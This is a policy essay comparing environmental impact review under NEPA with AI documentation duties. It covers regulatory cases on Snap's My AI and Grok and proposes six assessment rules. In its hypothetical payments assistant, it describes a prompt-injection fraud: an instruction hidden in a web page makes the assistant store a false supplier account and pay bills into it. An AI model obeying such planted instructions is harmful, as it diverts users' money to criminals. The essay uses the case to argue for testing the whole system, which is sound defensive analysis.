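The fifth version of Snap's assessment, dated November 2023, described the processing and its risks to teenagers in more detail than the earlier ones. In May 2024, the ICO announced that this version met the legal requirements and that it would take no enforcement action. It also said that Snap had put appropriate safeguards in place, and warned other companies to assess the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

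The ICO read five successive versions of Snap's assessment, told the company what was missing and got a fuller document. Nobody did this at Macondo, where several officials had pieces of the relevant information. The ICO could do it because it had a legal right to see the assessments, which Snap had never published.

Snap completed an adequate assessment only about nine months after the first British users got My AI, and the chatbot stayed available throughout. Snap paid no fine, so another company might conclude that it can launch with a thin assessment and improve it if anyone asks. Some of the delay was fair, because Snap had a right to answer provisional findings before the regulator acted on them. Still, for those nine months, the assessment Snap had written to meet the law's requirement of a prior assessment lacked the knowledge it was supposed to contain.

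### Grok on X

The third case is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into a large platform, X (formerly Twitter). Around the start of 2026, people discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or less, and would post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. X limited image generation to paying subscribers in January and then announced that it had blocked such edits.

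On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the DSA to examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, including the spread of illegal images. It is also examining whether X sent the Commission a dedicated risk assessment before introducing functions with a critical impact. The same day, the Commission extended an older case against X to cover its switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. Opening proceedings is not a finding that X broke the law, and the DSA sets no deadline for a decision.

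The Commission's question covers more than a model card normally does. An image model that can edit clothing has many innocent uses, and it is ordinary for a social network to let people reply to a stranger's photograph. Together they let anyone humiliate a stranger in front of that person's followers. A developer that tested Grok alone might have recorded how often it produced indecent images but missed the consequences of publishing them as replies. The DSA puts the duty on the platform, which chose to combine the two, and covers the service people use.

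It also shows a limit of prior assessment as a remedy. X could change the function within days, but the people in the photographs could not recover the images others had already copied. Any fine would come long after the harm.

### From platform functions to frontier models

The European Commission and the ICO could open the apps and look at the functions for themselves, which outsiders to an AI laboratory can rarely do. Anyone with a phone could see TikTok's points or talk to My AI, and Grok's images appeared in public. Once the regulators knew a function existed, they could ask for the assessment that should have come first. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the state learned of the danger from an accident. A regulator reading OpenAI's published cards would have had no reason to ask about a test OpenAI was running on an unreleased model.

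A legal deadline can still help with frontier models, because a missing report is as easy to spot as the missing assessment of TikTok Lite. SB 53 should make it harder to release a large model six weeks before publishing its safety results, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025. The case against TikTok supports the use of deadlines, but it gives no reason to think that a system card published on time will also be complete.

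The Snap case is slightly better evidence about content, since the ICO did make a company improve an assessment. But the risks were familiar, and the ICO had enforced data protection law for decades. Few public bodies can run the tests needed to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would sabotage its own monitoring. With Grok, the Commission could also use observed harm to check whether the developer had left out something important. A regulator may not be able to do that for these risks, because the harm may never occur during an investigation.

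The cases are also a poor sample. Regulators noticed them because the products were popular and the problems attracted publicity. Nobody knows how many other functions launched without a proper assessment, or how many harmful ideas platforms dropped after assessing them. Dropping a harmful idea would be the best result for such a law, but it would leave almost no public evidence.

A developer's own staff may be the best source on tests it ran but never mentioned. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates on the company's response. These protections cover only people responsible for assessing or managing the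 risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that nobody tested a new memory feature has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but leaving the test out of a system card may be legal.

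## A set of rules for AI documentation, applied to one release

A developer can obey current laws and still never test a new memory feature together with the tools that will use it. Six rules would make that kind of omission harder. A regulator could impose them, or a developer could adopt them voluntarily.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Record in environmental law |
|---|---|---|
| Assess together whatever will operate together | Splitting a project, or describing a model without its tools | Yes, in rulings on connected projects, though later ones weakened it |
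| Keep a running total of changes since the last full assessment | Small changes that add up | Partly: Europe counts earlier projects, but counting software updates is new |
| Reuse an earlier result only with a written comparison and an expiry date | Relying on a study that never covered the danger | Partly: NEPA's five-year limit dates from 2023, and a limit of months is new |
| Finish the assessment before each step that is hard to reverse, including staff use | Approval after the fact | Yes for construction and contracts, but new for staff use of a model |
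| List what the assessment leaves out, and why | A boundary that readers cannot see | Partly: agencies had to disclose missing information, but a list of missing components is new |
| Let someone other than the author contest the scope | Authors who set their own limits | Yes, through comments and lawsuits, but mostly new for system cards |

American lawmakers have recently been moving away from several of these ideas. The December 2026 act, as introduced in the Senate, would have had agencies omit from full statements any effects that were separate in time or place or came from other projects (Waters, *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, 2026). It would also have let an agency cover one action with two or more categorical exclusions (Congressional Research Service, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026*, 2026). The bill made an exception for overlapping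 exclusions based on size, acreage or cost, which would presumably stop an agency from clearing 20 acres under four 5-acre exclusions. But an agency might still excuse a road from review under one exclusion and a power line under another without assessing their combined effects.

### What the rules require

Two parts operate together if either can read the other's output or trigger its actions, regardless of who built them. A planned part also counts if the developer cites it as a reason for building the current one, as the Forest Service justified its road by the timber it would reach.

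The running total starts at zero after a full assessment and rises with every change to the model, its standing instructions, its tools or its permissions. Once the total passes a limit the developer published in advance, the developer writes a new full assessment. A changelog alone, like the one in the Reward Reports that Mehta and colleagues discuss, would record the four updates described below without requiring anyone to estimate their combined effect.

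A developer that reuses a result must write down what has changed since the test and run a new test for each difference that could matter. The result expires after 90 days in any case. Ninety days is a guess, but some limit is necessary, and a vague standard of similarity is easy to stretch. The House's SPEED Act, a separate bill from the one that became law, would have let agencies reuse a review for an action that was "substantially the same", according to Mondaq's *SPEED Act Passes House*. The Bureau of Land Management reasoned similarly when it treated a data centre as a solar plant.

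For an AI developer, the steps that are hard to reverse are the main training run, staff use with live accounts or a live internet connection, public release, and publication of the model's weights. This part of the rule is new, but it is evidently workable, since OpenAI already requires a review before staff use.

Each entry in the list of omissions names a component, gives the reason for leaving it out, and identifies who would have to assess it instead.

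The reviewer, the person who can contest the scope, must not report to the product's manager. The reviewer can order a missing test and keep a single permission switched off until the developer has run it. This power is milder than a court's injunction because a developer can usually release an assistant with one permission missing, while a pipeline is useless without its river crossing.

Outsiders can send objections to the reviewer, who may act on any of them. The December act is stricter, because challengers can sue only over an issue they raised themselves. Bookbinder points out that federal law normally lets people sue over an issue someone else raised, since the agency has had a chance to respond either way.

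### Four small updates

Suppose a developer sells an AI assistant that a million people use to run small businesses. The developer publishes a full system card on January 12. Between March and May, it releases four updates that give the assistant web browsing, memory and permission to make payments, without retraining the model. Its policy is to write another full assessment if a change would add more than $60,000 a month to its users' expected losses.

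| Update | Added loss, tested alone | Added loss, tested in the whole system | Total for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2: reads web pages | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| March 23: remembers facts between conversations | $15,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 |
| April 20: pays bills once the user confirms | $30,000 | $50,000 | $95,000 |
| May 11: pays saved payees without asking | $25,000 | $405,000 | $500,000 |

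The separate tests find $90,000 a month, or 18 percent of the total. Most of the rest comes from one kind of fraud. A criminal hides an instruction in a web page, telling the assistant that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant saves the false account in its memory and later pays the supplier's next bill into it.

Suppose the assistant opens 50 million pages a month and one page in 50,000 contains such an instruction, which makes 1,000 attempts. The assistant saves the false account in 20 percent of them, and half of those 200 users have a bill due to that supplier. That leads to 100 wrong payments. At $4,000 each, the criminals take $400,000 a month. As long as users confirm every payment, they catch 95 of the 100, and the loss is only $20,000. (The remaining $10,000 in the table comes from pages that trick the assistant into revealing what it has stored.)

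The fraud is impossible before the third update and small until the fourth, which looks like the most trivial change. It would also be easy to miss in an ordinary test. If the browsing team had the assistant read 10,000 typical web pages, there would be an 82 percent chance that none contained a planted instruction. A tester who suspected the problem could test the complete system on 100 pages with planted instructions and would see it save about 20 false accounts.

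The two approaches would produce these documents:

| Update | Narrow approach | Six rules |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | A release note on browsing, which refers to the January card for everything else | A two-page record that lists memory and payments as planned but untested |
| Memory | A release note on accuracy and deletion | A two-page record, with memory tested while browsing is on |
| Payments with confirmation | A short addendum on mistaken payments | A full assessment, because the running total has reached $95,000 |
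| Payments without confirmation | One line in the changelog | A second full assessment, because this change alone adds $405,000 |

Everything in the narrow documents could be accurate. Even adding up the separate results would have led to a full assessment in April, when the third update took the total past $60,000. But the total then goes back to zero, and the May update, tested alone, would add only $25,000. The running total reveals the fraud only if the developer also tests each change inside the complete system.

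The January card included a test of how often the model obeyed malicious instructions in documents that users pasted in. In March the developer could still cite that result for browsing if it noted that strangers write web pages and tested for the difference. The result expired on April 12, eight days before the assistant could spend money. Under the narrow approach, the developer could keep citing it as long as the model stayed the same.

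The developer's finance staff want to try the May update for a week before customers get it. Under the six rules they have to wait for the assessment, because their payments would go to real accounts and a bank may be unable to get the money back.

After reading the full assessment, the developer might require confirmation whenever a payee's bank details have changed. If users again catch 95 of every 100 wrong payments, the total falls from $500,000 to $120,000 a month. Regular bills would still go out without confirmation. None of the six rules requires this change, so the developer could read the assessment and release the update anyway, as an agency can go ahead with a project under NEPA.

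### Following the rules and still missing the fraud

A determined or careless developer could comply with every one of these rules and still leave the fraud out of its documents.

The developer could move payments to a subsidiary and describe the assistant as software that only "requests" them. A diagram of which parts can read from or trigger which others would expose this, and the developer's advertising might too, if it presents the two as one product. Tennessee Gas gave itself away similarly when it asked to combine the costs of pipeline projects that its regulator had reviewed separately.

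The running total depends on what the developer counts. If it counts only changes to the model's parameters, all four updates score zero. To prevent this, a regulator could draw up a short list of changes that always count, such as permission to spend money or to write to strangers. A developer might also carry out a superficial assessment and call it full to reset the total, so the reviewer should have to agree that the assessment was full before the total is reset.

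When the developer reuses the January result, it could truthfully list ten things that have stayed the same, including the model, the filters and the staff who ran the test, without mentioning that the assistant can now make payments. The comparison should therefore begin with the differences, taken from the engineers' changelog rather than the author's memory. It would also help if the reviewer picked one reused result at random and had someone repeat the test.

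Timing is easier to check, but a developer could still finish its assessment on May 10 after promising a bank in March that the feature would launch on May 11. To prevent this, the contract with the bank would have to make the launch conditional on the assessment. NOAA failed to include such a condition in its agreement with the Makah. The developer could also describe the staff trial as "testing". A record of when engineers first switched on each permission for a live account would show whether that description was accurate.

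A list of omissions could run to 300 entries, with the combination of browsing, memory and payments buried at number 214. Ranking the entries by possible loss would fix that, but the list would still miss any danger that nobody at the company had thought of. The company might discover such a danger only when the first customers to lose money complained. Investigators could at least check the list afterwards to learn whether the developer had misjudged the risk of fraud or never considered it.

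The developer could choose a friendly reviewer, allow little time for the review and acknowledge objections without addressing them. The rules could instead have a regulator appoint the reviewer and require the developer to publish its answers. The reviewer also needs to see the product plan and the changelog, because someone who reads only a draft that leaves out payments has no reason to ask about them. Even then, a reviewer who has spent a career in the same industry may overlook the same things as the author.

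### The case against borrowing from NEPA

People who want to reform environmental permitting would find NEPA an odd source of good rules. *Building Energy Dominance* (2026), from the conservative America First Policy Institute, describes industrial and transport projects as "too slow, with too few environmental benefits to justify the laborious regulatory process". Some Democrats make the same complaint. Representative Jared Golden, the SPEED Act's chief Democratic cosponsor, called the permitting process "onerous, overly complex and ripe for litigation abuses", according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. Eleven Democrats voted for the bill in the House.

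Full statements do take a long time. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions* cites a finding that preparation time grew by an average of 39.5 days a year between 2000 and 2018, which adds up to almost two years. But the trend has since reversed. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 full statements:

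| Year of the final statement | Median time | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.6 years | 24% |
| 2020 | 3.0 years | 30% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 39% |
| 2022 | 2.8 years | 41% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 33% |
| 2024 | 2.2 years | 41% |

The slowest reviews took far longer than the median. Between 2010 and 2024, agencies finished 118 statements within a year, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The council counted only finished statements, so a review that has been running since 2012 isn't in the figures. But it also didn't subtract time when work stopped for other reasons, such as a company changing its plans or losing its funding.

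Joule Post reports a much higher figure from the White House, an average of 4.5 years to review one energy project. The two figures are hard to compare because an average gives more weight to the slowest cases than a median does, and the White House may also be counting other permits.

Defenders of NEPA correctly reply that few projects need a full statement, but a power line is likely to be one of them. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that supports stronger regulation, adds that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay.

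The statements are long as well. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020) measured 656 of them from 2013 to 2018 and found that drafts had a median of 397 pages and an average of 575, without appendices. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) traces this partly to the courts. The earliest reviews were typically under ten pages, according to historians it cites. In 1971 the D.C. Circuit made clear that people could sue over a poor review, and agencies began to write more because leaving something out could lose them a case and adding a chapter took only time.

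Dobkin's best example of defensive paperwork is the environmental assessment for New York's plan to charge drivers for entering the busiest part of Manhattan. An assessment is supposed to be the short form, but this one ran to nearly 4,000 pages. New Jersey sued anyway, arguing that the plan needed a full statement. The suit was about air quality, but Dobkin suspects that the real objection was the cost to commuters, which New Jersey's governor had complained about. A long review can also leave out the main effect, as the Utah railway's statement did.

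Lawsuits add further delay. Dobkin cites an estimate that the median NEPA case lasts 23 months and that opponents challenge 30.8 percent of the Forest Service's full statements but only 1.9 percent of the Department of Energy's. A 2025 Resources for the Future study, reported by Joule Post, found that solar and wind projects took 53 months to start operating if someone sued and 38 months if nobody did. Some of the 15-month difference may be due to the projects themselves, since people tend to sue over large and unpopular ones. Joule Post also calculates that a challenge leaves the $845 million cost of a big solar plant tied up and earning nothing for the extra time. That overstates the damage if the suit comes before construction, when most of the money is unspent.

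Congress tried to deal with length and delay directly in 2023. A full statement may now have up to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and the agency has two years to write it. Appendices don't count towards the limit, so an agency can comply by moving material into them. It can also extend the deadline. A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), since withdrawn, required the agency to do so in writing and take only as much extra time as it needed. In January 2025 the council thought it too early to tell whether the deadline had made reviews any faster.

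Some reformers doubt that shorter is better. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, noted that the median length had fallen from 490 pages in 2016 to 312 in 2019, and warned that this could do as much harm as good. Like Ruple and Race, it pointed out that agencies with short timelines were more likely to be sued, though that doesn't prove haste caused the lawsuits.

### How much of this applies to the six rules

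The criticism that assessments are slow applies least here. Much of an environmental study's time goes to fieldwork and public consultation, and a survey of nesting birds has to wait for nesting season. The assistant's developer could test it on 100 planted web pages in an afternoon. The six rules also set no minimum period, and two of the four updates needed only a two-page record.

The rules would still cost money. Suppose a short document takes 2 days of someone's work and a full assessment takes 60, at $1,000 a day. For the four updates, the narrow approach costs $8,000 and the six rules cost $124,000. The extra $116,000 is less than one month of the $380,000 monthly losses the rules would prevent here, but most series of updates won't contain a fault like this one. Assuming such a fault would otherwise go unnoticed for three months, the rules pay for themselves only if at least about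 one series in ten contains one. Nobody knows the real proportion. A developer whose assistant can't touch money or private data should probably set a much higher threshold for requiring a full assessment.

Defensive paperwork is harder to prevent. Authors who fear the reviewer add pages, but with nothing to fear they would write as little as possible, which is what Bookbinder predicts agencies will do now that courts can't cancel their approvals. The six rules are meant to avoid both problems by keeping the penalty small and specific. The reviewer can demand one missing test but can't reject the whole document for being incomplete, so authors have less reason to write 300 pages as a precaution. This may not be enough, because lawyers will still advise companies to mention everything, particularly if customers can later use the document in court.

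A rival or a campaign group might also use objections to stall a product. The rules could require each objection to name a component and explain how it leads to harm, which would filter out form letters. This matters because, as Mehta and colleagues point out, organisations rarely have the staff to deal with comments on the scale that large environmental projects now attract. The rules could also give the reviewer ten working days to decide, with only the disputed permission staying off in the meantime. Dobkin expects opponents who can no longer win under NEPA to try other federal, state or local laws, and an AI developer's opponents could do the same if these rules limited their objections.

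### Trade secrets, dangerous details and speed

One objection from AI developers is that full documentation would give away trade secrets. This is usually unconvincing for components that customers already use. Anyone with the assistant can see that it pays saved suppliers without asking, so the developer gives away no secret by saying whether it tested this. The developer can also describe what a filter is for and how often it fails without publishing how the filter works.

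The objection is much stronger for plans. If the developer's March record lists payments as the next step, its competitors learn about them seven weeks early. The developer could give that part of the record to the reviewer in confidence and publish it at launch. But customers and outside researchers then couldn't contest the scope in March, when it would be easiest to change, and would have to rely on the reviewer to do it.

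Some details would also help criminals. They could copy the supplier fraud from an exact description published before the developer had fixed the fault. Security researchers have long dealt with this by telling the company first and publishing once a repair is available. In the meantime the developer could switch the permission off, or warn users to check any change in bank details, without explaining the method. This works for faults that someone can repair, but if a test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the details may never be safe to publish. The public document can state that the developer ran such a test and whether the model passed, but readers will have to trust whoever saw the details.

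The last objection is that developers release new versions too quickly to assess each one. A developer that put out a new version every month, as OpenAI has sometimes done, would release 26 of them in the time that the median environmental statement took in 2024. It couldn't do a new study for each version, but it could run the same automated tests on all of them. Mehta and colleagues suggest building on HELM, a standard set of tests that runs language models through the same scenarios and scores them on seven measures, including accuracy, bias and toxicity. The developer could rerun such tests overnight and use human testers only when a change takes the running total past the limit. It could also start assessments early. The developer of the assistant knew in March that payments were coming, so it had seven weeks to prepare the April assessment.

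Urgent repairs need an exception. If the developer discovers the fraud after release, it should turn off unconfirmed payments within the hour and document the change afterward. The exception should cover only changes that remove a permission or close a security hole. Otherwise, developers will label many non-urgent updates as urgent.

A developer that waits two weeks for an assessment may also lose customers to one that doesn't. A voluntary documentation rule can't fix this, but a legal duty on both companies would fix it, at least within one country's market.

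The developer has no good way to handle harms that take months to appear. A tester can discover in a day that the assistant saves false bank details, but no test can settle between monthly releases whether users gradually stop checking their own accounts because the assistant seems reliable. The developer can only list that harm as untested, watch for it after release, and be ready to bring back the confirmation step.
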